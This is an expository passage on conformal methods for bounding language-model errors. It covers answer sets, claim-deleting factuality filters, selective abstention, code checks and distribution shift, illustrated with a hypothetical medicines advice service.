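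To build the set, CPQ gives each sampled answer a nonconformity score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and gives the label "everything else" a score of 2 minus the missing mass. A conformal threshold on these scores determines what goes into the set. Because "everything else" never scores below 1, it is added only after all the sampled answers. The deployer can choose any coverage target and sampling budget, but with a higher target or a smaller budget, more sets contain the label.

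Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, on small open models, with each method drawing the same number of samples on average. The table gives the share of sets that included "everything else".

| Questions | Target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
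| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

The older methods have no such label, so Noorani and colleagues had to add it. Each test used at most 300 questions, half of them for calibration, and the results varied a lot between random splits. The difference is large for shapes and GSM8K, but for dates the gap between CPQ and Conformal Language Modeling is smaller than that variation. CPQ also keeps more of the sampled answers, so its sets are often larger.

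The missing mass describes what the model might still write, which may not include the right answer. Noorani and colleagues derive their rules for an ideal model whose replies follow the same distribution as the right answers. A real model may repeat the same mistake in every sample. The estimated missing mass is then zero, and if this happens on a calibration question, the right answer gets the worst possible score, 2. Coverage remains valid because the threshold accounts for such scores. But enough of these mistakes push the threshold to 2, and "everything else" then appears in every set.

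### What a "reliability level" means

Mouzouni reduces the whole procedure to one number for each model and task. The deployer asks every calibration question ten times, groups the matching answers and checks whether the most frequent one is right:

reliability level = (questions whose most frequent answer is right) / (n + 1)

GPT-4.1 has a reliability level of 94.6% on GSM8K, and GPT-4.1-nano has a level of 66.5% on MMLU. With 500 calibration questions each, these levels correspond to 474 and 333 correct answers. The reliability level is therefore the accuracy of majority voting, adjusted slightly downward.

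Mouzouni presents the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the majority answer will be right on new questions. This holds on average over calibration sets, because with n checked answers the expected level is the true accuracy multiplied by n/(n + 1). For a single calibration set, the level can easily be too high. Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 checks are enough. But if 45 of 50 majority answers are right, the reliability level is 88.2%, while a standard binomial calculation gives 95% confidence only that the true accuracy is at least 80%.

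The level is the same for an answer on which all ten samples agree and one with four votes out of ten, so it is not the probability that a particular answer is right. The constant score in the table of ten replies has the same weakness. If the medicines service treated a level of 88.2% as that probability, every majority answer would be above its threshold of 5/6, and the service would show them all without a check, including the dangerous ones.

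The reliability level also applies only to the procedure that produced it. Mouzouni describes repeated sampling as a one-off cost of evaluation, but if a service then shows users single replies, the measured accuracy no longer applies. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 6.4% of questions with one sample and 4.6% with a majority vote of ten. GPT-4.1's reliability level on TruthfulQA was 96.8%, but the model judged which of its own answers were correct, so that figure is less trustworthy than the GSM8K one. A deployer can still use the reliability level to rule out a model that is too weak for a task, provided the calibration questions come from its own users.

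### When does a set of answers help?

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) cites evidence that prediction sets improve human decisions, but only for tasks with a fixed list of options. Free-text sets are harder to use. A caller who receives both "ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" and "they are safe together" has the right answer but no way to identify it. Coverage requires only one acceptable reply, so adding false replies never lowers it.

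A set of answers is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A programmer can run five candidate functions against a test suite and keep one that passes. A pharmacist can probably choose between two draft replies faster than they can write a new one, and the second draft may include a risk that the first leaves out.

The service can also act on the most cautious answer in a set without showing the set to anyone. If the set includes the right answer, this action is at least as cautious as the right answer requires, so with 90% coverage the service is cautious enough for at least 90% of questions on average. This also causes false alarms, because a single stray warning among ten samples can send a caller to a doctor unnecessarily if it passes the threshold. When a set includes "everything else", it has no most cautious answer, so the service has to pass the question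 to the pharmacist or decline to answer.

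## Can false claims be removed from a long answer with a guarantee?

A caller who receives a set of contradictory replies still has to choose between them. When replies are long, the medicines service can instead return a single reply and delete the claims most likely to be false. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use a calibration set to decide how much to delete, so that a chosen share of replies, such as 90%, contain only true claims. Their method, conformal factuality, needs only the model's text.

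### Deleting claims until the rest is true

The method has five steps:

1. Split each reply into claims, short statements that a grader can check one at a time.
2. Give each claim a confidence score. The most effective score in their tests was frequency, which counts how many of five further replies contain the claim.
3. Mark every claim in the n calibration replies as true or false, and record the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each reply. A filter has to delete everything up to that score to leave only true claims.
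4. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
5. In a new reply, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold and merge the others into a text.

Suppose the service has four calibration replies and scores each claim by the share of ten further replies that contain it.

| Reply | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | Highest false score |
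|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | none | below all others |
| C | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 |

For a 60% target, k is 3 and the threshold is 0.6. A new reply makes four claims: ibuprofen can raise lithium levels (1.0), the risk is greater in older people (0.8), paracetamol is usually a safer choice (0.7), and levels take several months to rise (0.5). The filter deletes the last claim, which is false. With an 80% target, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the filter also deletes the true claim about paracetamol. With a 90% target, k is 5, but there are only four calibration scores, so the service has to delete every claim.

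The proof applies the ranking argument for split conformal prediction to the highest score of any false claim in each reply. The new reply's score is among the three lowest of the five with probability 3/5, and when it is, the filter removes every false claim.

Deleting text may seem to be the opposite of returning a larger set of answers, but Mohri and Hashimoto show that the two are equivalent. They associate each reply with the set of all statements that entail it, meaning statements from which it follows. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and from every other statement that places his birth in that state. A reply is correct exactly when the full truth belongs to its set. If E(c) is the set for a single claim c, the set for a whole reply is

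E(reply) = E(c₁) ∩ E(c₂) ∩ … ∩ E(cₘ)

Deleting a claim removes a restriction, so the set of statements the reply allows can only grow. A reply with no claims allows every statement, including the truth. The filter can therefore meet any target if it has enough calibration replies, whereas sets of sampled answers fall short when the model never writes a correct one.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. The share of replies without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore (biographies), from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions (Google searches), and from 75% to 95% on MATH. The method kept most claims, although a typical biography lost about half of its claims at the 80% target. Each calibration set had only 25 replies, and measured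 correctness had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits.

### One threshold for all topics

The target is again an average over all questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold for eight topics with an 80% target. For Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, the filtered text was fully correct for 88% of films but only 65% of artworks. The filter also deleted about 83% of the claims, although only about 14% were false.

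Cherian and colleagues had found the same unevenness in biographies. They corrected it with a threshold function for overlapping groups, which deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. Instead of predefining groups, Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small network that uses a question's embedding to predict how strict the threshold should be. On Gemma's replies, this brought correctness to between 78% and 81% on every topic without deleting noticeably more claims overall. However, their claim score needs token probabilities, and they used 300 replies per topic.

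### Keeping more of the answer

The filter deletes so many true claims because its scores separate true from false claims poorly. Cherian and colleagues tested it on medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a 90% target, the filter kept 24% of claims using the frequency score and 39% using a learned score.

Cherian and colleagues call their learning procedure conditional boosting. It learns how to weight four scores: frequency, the model's own rating of the claim, the claim's position in the reply, and P(True), which needs log-probabilities. The procedure splits some graded replies in two, computes the threshold for the current weights on one part, and counts how many claims survive on the other. It then adjusts the weights so that more survive, and repeats this with new splits. Because the count changes in jumps, the procedure uses a smooth approximation of it. The threshold also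 changes with the weights, and they derived a formula for how fast. They use the group-wise threshold during learning because weights chosen only to satisfy an average guarantee can make some groups much less reliable. The final calibration uses different replies, so learning the weights does not invalidate the guarantee.

Their second method, level-adaptive conformal prediction, lets the guarantee vary between replies and tries to preserve a fixed amount of text. For each question, it first estimates the highest probability of correctness it can guarantee while keeping at least 70% of the claims. It then calibrates the threshold function with a separate target for each question. In one example, a reply about how often people need the shingles vaccine, the filter deletes nearly everything at a fixed 90% but keeps almost the whole reply at 63%. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities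 ranged from about 50% to 85%.

A variable promise is useful only if it is accurate. For any listed group G and range of probabilities I, the method guarantees that

P(all remaining claims are true | stated probability in I, question in G) = average stated probability in that group and range

For instance, when the stated probability for replies about interactions is between 60% and 65%, on average 60% to 65% of those replies will be free of false claims.

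Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that high-stakes uses need a fixed error rate. On biographies, they set the level-adaptive method to keep about as much text as their own method, and 72% of its replies were fully correct, compared with 90% for their method. But the level-adaptive method does not guarantee 90% for a reply it labels 63%, and the medicines service can use that label directly. Since 63% is below the service's threshold of 5/6, it sends the reply to the pharmacist, who gets a nearly complete text to check. Few replies would have a label high enough to skip the check. The service would also need far more data than it has, since Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 questions to learn the scores and levels and another 2,354 for calibration.

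Noh and colleagues' own method keeps the fixed target and improves the score. Three open models rate every claim, and the method combines their ratings using learned weights. It then sorts the claims from most to least certain and multiplies the combined ratings down the list, stopping when the product falls below a calibrated threshold. Combined ratings of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6 give running products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. If the ratings were exact probabilities and errors were independent, the product would be the probability that all the claims kept so far are true. Neither condition holds, and calibration corrects for that.

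At a 90% target on medical questions, this method kept 50% of claims, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's. The 2% is probably too low a baseline, because Cherian and colleagues kept 24% with a plain frequency score on a very similar set of questions. All the replies came from older models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Still, a deployer can use this kind of score with any API, and it takes one short call per claim to each of the three models.

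### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims independently works for lists of facts but can break a calculation. Suppose a reply contains five claims: a child weighs 20 kg, the dose is 10 mg per kg, the child therefore needs 200 mg, the syrup contains 20 mg per ml, and the child should take 10 ml. If the filter deletes only the dose per kg, the remaining claims may all be true, but the reply no longer justifies the 200 mg.

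*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard called coherent factuality, which is stricter than requiring each claim to be true. A reply meets it if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To enforce this, a language model draws a dependency graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The filter first removes claims whose risk score is above a threshold, then removes every claim that depends on a removed claim. In the example, deleting the dose per kg also deletes the 200 mg and the 10 ml, leaving only the weight and the strength of the syrup.

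This produces at most m + 1 versions of a reply with m claims, from the empty reply to the full one. Calibration finds how far the risk threshold can rise in each graded reply before a version stops being coherent, then takes a conformal quantile of these limits. The risk score can also use the graph. In one variant, half of a claim's score comes from the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

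Rubin-Toles and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, using graphs generated by GPT-4o. It kept close to 80% of claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of claims at 85%. Mohri and Hashimoto's older filter missed its targets under this stricter definition. But with either filter, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions at the 90% target contained a correct final answer. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model to complete, the error rate fell from 28% to 11%, compared with 17% using the older filter. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the completed solutions because they are new text.

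The promised minimum rate of correctness holds with any dependency graph, as long as the grader judges the filtered versions themselves. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable, but the guarantee does not require them. A bad graph mainly makes the filter delete too much. This is a practical problem for long replies, since GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for solutions with many steps. Its graphs for biographies, which have little logical order, made no sense and contained loops.

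### How often does the filter return nothing?

All these guarantees count an empty reply as correct. If the answer rate is the share of questions for which at least one claim survives, then

guaranteed rate = (1 − answer rate) + answer rate × share of non-empty replies that are fully correct

A filter can therefore reach 90% even if its non-empty replies are much less reliable than that.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested conformal factuality on GPT-6 Luna, a current model, which searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The last column of the table is the answer rate multiplied by the column before it.

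| Questions | Target | Answer rate | Claims kept | Non-empty replies fully supported | Questions with a fully supported, non-empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | no filter | 100% | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% | 71% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% | 35% |
| Natural Questions | no filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 43% |
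| Natural Questions | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 15% |
| TriviaQA | no filter | 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% | 49% |

Non-empty replies became more reliable, but fewer callers would have received a fully supported one. On Natural Questions with a 90% target, the filter prevented about 27 flawed replies per 100 questions, but also 22 good ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, gives a more extreme case. With a 95% target on Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's filtered replies counted as correct 96% of the time, but only 10% had any content, and 72% of those were fully supported.

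Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on the losses from checks and flawed replies. Suppose the medicines service shows every non-empty reply and sends the rest to the pharmacist, with the same losses as before (1 for a check, 6 for a flawed reply). If its results matched those for Natural Questions, the total loss over 100 questions would be about 208 with no filter, 96 with a 90% target and 94 with a 95% target. Checking everything would give a loss of 100, so the filter would be only slightly better than that. With the TriviaQA results, the loss would be 62 with the 95% target and 88 with no filter. These totals treat a shortened reply as if it were as useful as a complete one.

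The figures are rough, because each dataset had only 60 questions and the 100 random splits reused them. They also depend on a weak score. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by multiplying how closely its embedding matched a retrieved passage by how well that passage matched the search query. Like other scores based on embeddings, this measures whether a claim is on topic more than whether it is true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also finds that the choice of score is critical for filters that use retrieved documents. Defenders of conformal factuality can fairly reply that the guarantee holds for any score and that better scores keep more text, as Noh and colleagues showed. Mohri and Hashimoto also found that their filter mostly shortened biographies instead of emptying them.

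### What the remaining text leaves out

A filtered reply can contain only true claims and still mislead. Suppose the model writes that a patient can take ibuprofen with lithium if a doctor monitors their blood, and the splitter turns this into two claims. If the filter deletes the claim about monitoring, the remaining advice is dangerous. A grader who sees each claim separately may have marked both as true.

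The theory doesn't allow the obvious remedy, which is to penalise missing warnings. Cherian and colleagues extend the guarantee to any loss that is zero for an empty reply and never rises when the filter deletes a claim, and a penalty for omissions breaks both conditions. The service could instead count only false reassurances as errors and exempt warnings from deletion. This loss meets the conditions, but callers would receive every warning the model wrote, including some false ones.

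The guarantee also depends on how the service splits the answer into claims, grades them and merges those that survive. If the splitter treats "ibuprofen raises lithium levels within an hour" as one claim, removing the wrong time also removes the true warning. Using a language model to merge the surviving claims into fluent text can introduce new errors. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the surviving claims next to the merged text so that users can compare them. It is simpler to ask the model for short sentences and delete whole sentences, which requires no splitter or merger.

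The grader's mistakes carry over into the guarantee, as they do with prediction sets. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had written. In Rehman and Yeh's test, GPT-6 Luna graded its own claims. A pharmacist would be more reliable, but would have to judge 3,000 claims to grade 300 calibration replies of ten claims each.

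A filter can't add a fact that the reply lacks, even with perfect grading. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore select among whole replies instead of editing one. They sample 20 replies to a question, multiply the claim scores within each, and discard replies whose product is below a calibrated threshold. The system then picks one of the remaining replies at random or, with a small fixed weight, abstains. If no reply passes, it always abstains. This method controls the same error rate as the filter but returns replies intact.

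They compared the two approaches using Llama-3.3-70B. On MATH, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left a large share of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Among the solutions that whole-reply selection returned, the share that were complete rose with the target. On biographies, a model acting as judge rated the selected replies as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones. However, the judge rated heavily edited biographies above refusals, so the filter did better once abstentions were counted. The selected biographies were also slightly more likely to contain an error. At the earlier price of 2.8 cents per reply, generating 20 replies would cost the service 56 cents per question before scoring any claims.

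## Can a model be made to abstain at a guaranteed error rate?

Instead of editing a doubtful reply, the medicines service can withhold it. Answering only when a confidence score reaches a threshold is called selective prediction. Training can also teach a model to decline, but here a program outside the model makes the decision. (Papers on selective prediction often call the answer rate "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set.)

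### The trade-off between errors and answers

A graph can show the answer rate on the horizontal axis and the share of given answers that are wrong on the vertical axis. At a high enough threshold, the service answers nothing. As the threshold falls, the service gives more answers, starting with those that score highest, and the curve extends to the right. The score affects the curve's path but not its endpoint, which is always the model's overall error rate because the service answers everything at that point.

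For the ten replies in the first table, a perfect score would rank the eight right replies first, so the error rate would stay at zero up to an answer rate of 80%, then rise to 11% at 90% and 20% at 100%. A random score would give an error rate of 20% on average at every answer rate. The stated scores have only two levels, so the model can either answer half the questions with no errors or answer all of them with 20% wrong. The constant score allows only the second option.

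A remap that keeps the replies in the same order changes the thresholds but not the curve. To lower the curve, the service needs evidence that helps it rank replies better, such as the check against the official leaflet.

Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the error rate. If the highest-scoring of ten replies is wrong, a service that shows only that reply has an error rate of 100%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, prove that raising the threshold never increases the error rate if the score is perfectly calibrated, because it always removes the least accurate replies. Real scores don't guarantee this, particularly when a model repeats its mistakes confidently.

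### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

A "10% error rate" can mean that 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, or that 10% of the answers given are wrong. The two are related by

share of all questions answered wrongly = answer rate × share of given answers that are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people call the service. It answers 200 of them and gets half of those answers wrong. That is 100 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, so the service meets a 10% limit on the first rate, but a caller who gets an answer has a 50% chance of being misled. With the earlier losses (6 for a wrong answer, 1 for a check), the 100 errors and 800 checks give a total loss of 1,400, compared with 1,000 for checking every reply.

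A limit on the share of all questions that are answered wrongly helps a deployer budget the total number of errors. A caller deciding whether to trust an answer needs a limit on the share of answers that are wrong. The deployer needs to know the answer rate to convert one limit into the other. If the service answers 80% of questions, a 10% limit on the first share means that at most 12.5% of answers are wrong.

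The error rate over all questions is easier to control than the error rate among given answers. Raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but never add them, so the loss never rises and conformal risk control applies directly. The second rate can rise or fall. If a higher threshold cuts the given answers from 30 with 3 wrong to 10 with 2 wrong, the total number of errors falls, but that rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

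Even the second rate is an average, so reliable replies can offset unreliable ones. Suppose 700 replies are wrong 5% of the time and 100 are wrong 60% of the time. Their combined error rate is 11.9%, so a method that shows as many replies as a limit of 1/6 allows would show all 800. But showing the last 100 results in a loss of 360, compared with 100 for checking them. A service that knows its losses should therefore use them to set its threshold. A guaranteed limit makes more sense when a contract or a regulator fixes the acceptable error rate.

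### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control the first rate. In their experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 0.9. The model then judged how similar each extra response was to the first, given the question. The confidence score is the number of matches, from 0 to 10, which they call the match count. Computing it requires only the model's text output. In a second version, a single prompt asks the model for the number of matches, and the score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the model's probability for each. This version takes less compute and gives a finer scale, but it requires log-probabilities.

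The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold that keeps this loss within the limit.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person with a given schedule could have gone somewhere. Answers to the puzzles are often long. The table gives results for the largest calibration sets (800 and 3,200 questions). The last column is the second-to-last column divided by the answer rate.

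| Questions | Limit | Score | Answer rate | All questions answered wrongly | Given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | match count | 59.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | expected match count | 66.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | log-probability | 38.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | match count | 86.0% | 13.4% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | expected match count | 88.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
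| TriviaQA | 20% | log-probability | 62.9% | 14.3% | 22.7% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | match count | 0% | 0% | – |
| TriviaQA | 10% | expected match count | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | log-probability | 45.6% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

The limit is met in every row. On the puzzles, agreement between samples works much better than log-probability, which is a poor guide to whether long answers are correct. But on TriviaQA, when the limit on the expected match count fell from 20% to 10%, the share of given answers that were wrong rose from 16.0% to 20.5%, which is about what it would be if the model answered everything. Per 100 questions, the stricter limit prevented 7 wrong answers but also 47 right ones.

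A deployer who sees only text can use just one of the three scores, the plain match count. At the 10% error limit, using this score meant abstaining on every question. Even answers with the maximum of ten matches were wrong too often, so the threshold had to be set higher than any answer could reach.

The guarantee depends on the grader's accuracy. On the puzzles, Gemini compared each answer with the reference and accepted it if their similarity was at least 7 out of 10. A manual check of 100 pairs found 4 grading mistakes, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues conclude that the true error rate is on average at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. A deployer who wants a true limit of 10% would then have to calibrate to 5%.

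### Limiting errors among the answers given

Lee and colleagues control the second rate with a method called selective generation. For each candidate threshold, the simplest version counts how many questions in the calibration set the model answers and how many of those answers are wrong, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It searches for the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The search tries about log₂ n thresholds, so the method divides the allowed chance of a wrong bound among them.

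With 300 graded replies, the medicines service tests 9 thresholds. For 90% confidence overall, it can allow a 1.1% chance of wrongly certifying each one. If 150 replies pass one of these thresholds, the service can certify an error rate of at most 10% only if no more than 6 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 4%.

Lee and colleagues count a generated answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, because requiring an exact match would reject many good answers. For the medicines service, however, this test would accept some dangerous advice. "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, so double your lithium dose" would pass because it entails the correct warning.

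People have to label whether each generated answer entails its reference. To save some of this work, the full method also uses examples with a reference answer but no human label. An entailment classifier labels these, and the human-labelled examples show how often it errs. The correction is

true errors = answers the classifier rejects + wrong answers it accepts − right answers it rejects

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers. The classifier rejects 200, including 40 that are correct, and accepts 20 that are wrong. The model therefore made 200 + 20 − 40 = 180 errors. The method uses upper bounds for the 200 and the 20 and a lower bound for the 40, so the result is an upper bound on the number of errors.

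Lee and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with a 25% error limit and 98% confidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of questions and got 16% of those wrong. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered 32% and got 7% of those wrong. The method answered about as many questions with three quarters of the human labels and 10,000 unlabelled examples as the simplest version did with all the labels.

The measured error rates are well below 25%, especially for Alpaca, so the method declined many questions that it could have answered within the limit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose. They also started with 4,595 human labels for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 for Alpaca, far more than the medicines service can afford. The method found a threshold that met the limit for both models when it scored answers by agreement between samples, which a deployer can measure through any API,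 but it found none for either model when it used only the probability of the whole answer.

### When tests supply the labels

Code is easier to grade than prose because a computer can run it. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, apply selective generation to programming problems and obtain all their labels automatically. They use fuzzing, which runs a program on many randomly altered inputs, to get at least 600 pairs of inputs and correct outputs per problem from the reference solution. A generated program must reproduce enough of those outputs to count as correct.

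The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Limit on wrong programs among those given | Answer rate | Given programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 23.4% |
| 30% | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| 25% | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| 20% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| 15% | 7.6% | 4.3% |

The answer rate drops sharply between the last two rows, partly because the method sets aside 5 percentage points of the limit for mistakes in the automatic labels. A 15% limit therefore leaves 10% to cover both the model's own errors and the statistical margin.

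These error rates also depend on a lenient definition of "correct". By default, Jeong and colleagues require a program to pass only about 65% of the tests. Few programmers would accept that standard. A deployer can set a stricter one, but the model would probably answer less often. Their default confidence score is the average log-probability per token, which many current APIs don't return. When they used GPT-4o's verbalized confidence instead, the error rate exceeded the limit.

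Tests can also provide evidence about a new program. Jeong and colleagues tried a score that gave equal weight to log-probability and the share of additional tests passed. With a 25% limit, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 58% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and its error rate fell from 49% to 15%. The score requires tests for the new task, which a deployer may not have.

In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write the tests itself. Their system, CodeRefuser, samples 64 programs and 64 tests per task and groups programs that give identical outputs. If no group is large enough, it refuses the task. The model often writes invalid tests, such as one for the −1st Fibonacci number. Correct programs may handle such inputs differently, which would make them look inconsistent. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests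 that crash many programs or produce very diverse outputs.

On MBPP with a 20% failure limit, CodeRefuser had to refuse about 30% of tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while a score based on token probabilities had to refuse more than 80%. But the limit applies to all tasks, including refused ones, so up to 29% of the accepted tasks could count as failures. The measure of failure is also lenient. By default, Zhou and colleagues use the chance that three sampled programs are all wrong. If 58% of the programs for a task are wrong, that chance is only 0.58³, or about 20%, although a user who receives one program has a 58% chance of getting a wrong one. In their main test on MBPP, the model could solve about half of the tasks that the full system refused, by this standard. At the earlier price of 2.8 cents per reply, 64 programs would cost $1.79 per task before any tests.

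### When no threshold meets the target

A target error rate may be unachievable because the highest-scoring answers contain too many errors. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its samples all agree on 70% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. It then gives unanimous right answers to 56% of all questions and unanimous wrong answers to 10%. Even if the service answers only when all samples agree, about 15% of its answers are wrong. Meeting a 10% limit would require a different score or a better model.

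A service with too few labels may also be unable to certify its target error rate, even if the model makes no mistakes. With 300 graded replies, 9 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, the service needs at least 43 replies above a threshold, all correct, to certify a 10% limit on the error rate. A 5% limit requires 88 such replies, and a 1% limit requires 448, which is more than the service has.

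Methods differ in what they do when they can't meet the error limit and still answer questions. Conformal abstention declines everything, which meets the limit but makes the service useless. Selective generation returns the threshold with the lowest bound it found, together with that bound, as it did for Jeong and colleagues with CodeLlama, an older open model, at a 30% limit. A deployer who uses the threshold without reading the bound may wrongly think the 30% limit is guaranteed.

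A stated error limit therefore means little without the answer rate and the share of all questions answered correctly. A drop in that share shows how many correct answers are lost to meet the limit. In the TriviaQA results, the share fell from 74% to 28%.

### Regenerating, escalating or declining

The service can do more than show a reply or decline. A gating program can show replies with high scores and ask the model to try again when a score is low. If the second reply also scores low, the program can pass the question to the pharmacist or, at night, decline.

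Retrying when the model abstains can raise the error rate among the replies shown. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and a threshold lets through half of its right replies and a tenth of its wrong ones. After one attempt, the service answers 42% of callers, and 4.8% of those replies are wrong. If attempts are independent, retrying raises the answer rate and leaves the error rate unchanged. But if the model always gets the same questions wrong, each retry gives a wrong reply another chance to pass the threshold. With up to five attempts, the answer rate rises to 86% and the error rate doubles to 9.6%. With unlimited attempts, the error rate would reach 20%, the same as with no threshold.

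A threshold calibrated on first replies is not valid for a gate that regenerates replies. The service has to run the whole gate, including every retry, on its graded questions and grade the final reply. It can then use Learn-then-Test to approve combinations of thresholds and retry limits. To keep the error rate among shown replies at or below α, it can assign a loss of 1 − α to a wrong reply, −α to a right one and 0 when it shows nothing. The average loss is at most zero exactly when that target is met.

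Escalation needs the same treatment, because if a stronger model answers the difficult questions, its errors count towards the rate that callers experience. Suppose the first model answers 60% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong, while the stronger one answers another 20% and gets 20% of those wrong. The combined error rate is 7 in 80, or 8.75%, which meets a 10% limit. But callers whose questions go to the stronger model face a 20% error rate, twice the limit, so the service may prefer a separate limit for each route. The pharmacist adds no errors under the earlier assumption, but can check only a limited number of replies a day. The service can pick the approved setting with the lowest total loss among those that keep checks within that number.

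## What happens to the guarantees when the prompts change?

The service uses graded questions to set its thresholds for answer sets, claim filters and abstention. The guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the graded ones, but the questions the service receives change over time. More callers ask about cold remedies in winter, a news story can bring a week of questions about one rare medicine, and a new partner clinic may send questions in its own format. A difference between the conditions of calibration and those of use is called distribution shift.

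### New questions or new answers

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question stays the same. The news story is an example. The other possibility is that the relation between questions and right answers changes. If a regulator revises its advice on two medicines, callers may ask exactly what they asked before, but the right option is now "avoid the combination" instead of "monitor the patient". The old labels for that pair are then wrong, and the pharmacist has to mark them again. (Scores can also change while questions and answers stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found this when it varied a model's temperature and numerical precision.)

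A change in the mix can do a lot of damage by itself. In the earlier example, coverage was 94% for common medicines and 54% for rare ones, which made up 10% of questions. If their share rises to 30%, average coverage falls from 90% to

0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.82

A separate threshold for each group would have kept coverage at 90% for any mix of groups, provided that the questions within each group stayed similar. A separate threshold for each right answer gives the same protection when "avoid" becomes the right answer more often, which is called label shift. Separate thresholds are the easiest defence against distribution shift, but they work only for groups that the service defined in advance and has enough labels for.

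### How far can coverage fall?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P be the distribution of the right option's nonconformity score on calibration questions, and Q its distribution on new questions. A set contains the right option when this score is at or below the threshold t. That is one of the events in the definition, so

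Q(score ≤ t) ≥ P(score ≤ t) − d

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at least 1 − α. Therefore

coverage on new questions ≥ 1 − α − d

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.2, coverage can fall to 70% but no lower. In the example, 20% of the questions switched from common to rare medicines, so the distance is at most 0.2. Coverage fell only to 82%, because the sets still contained the right option for over half of the questions about rare medicines. It would have fallen to 70% only if the sets had covered all the replaced questions and none of the new ones.

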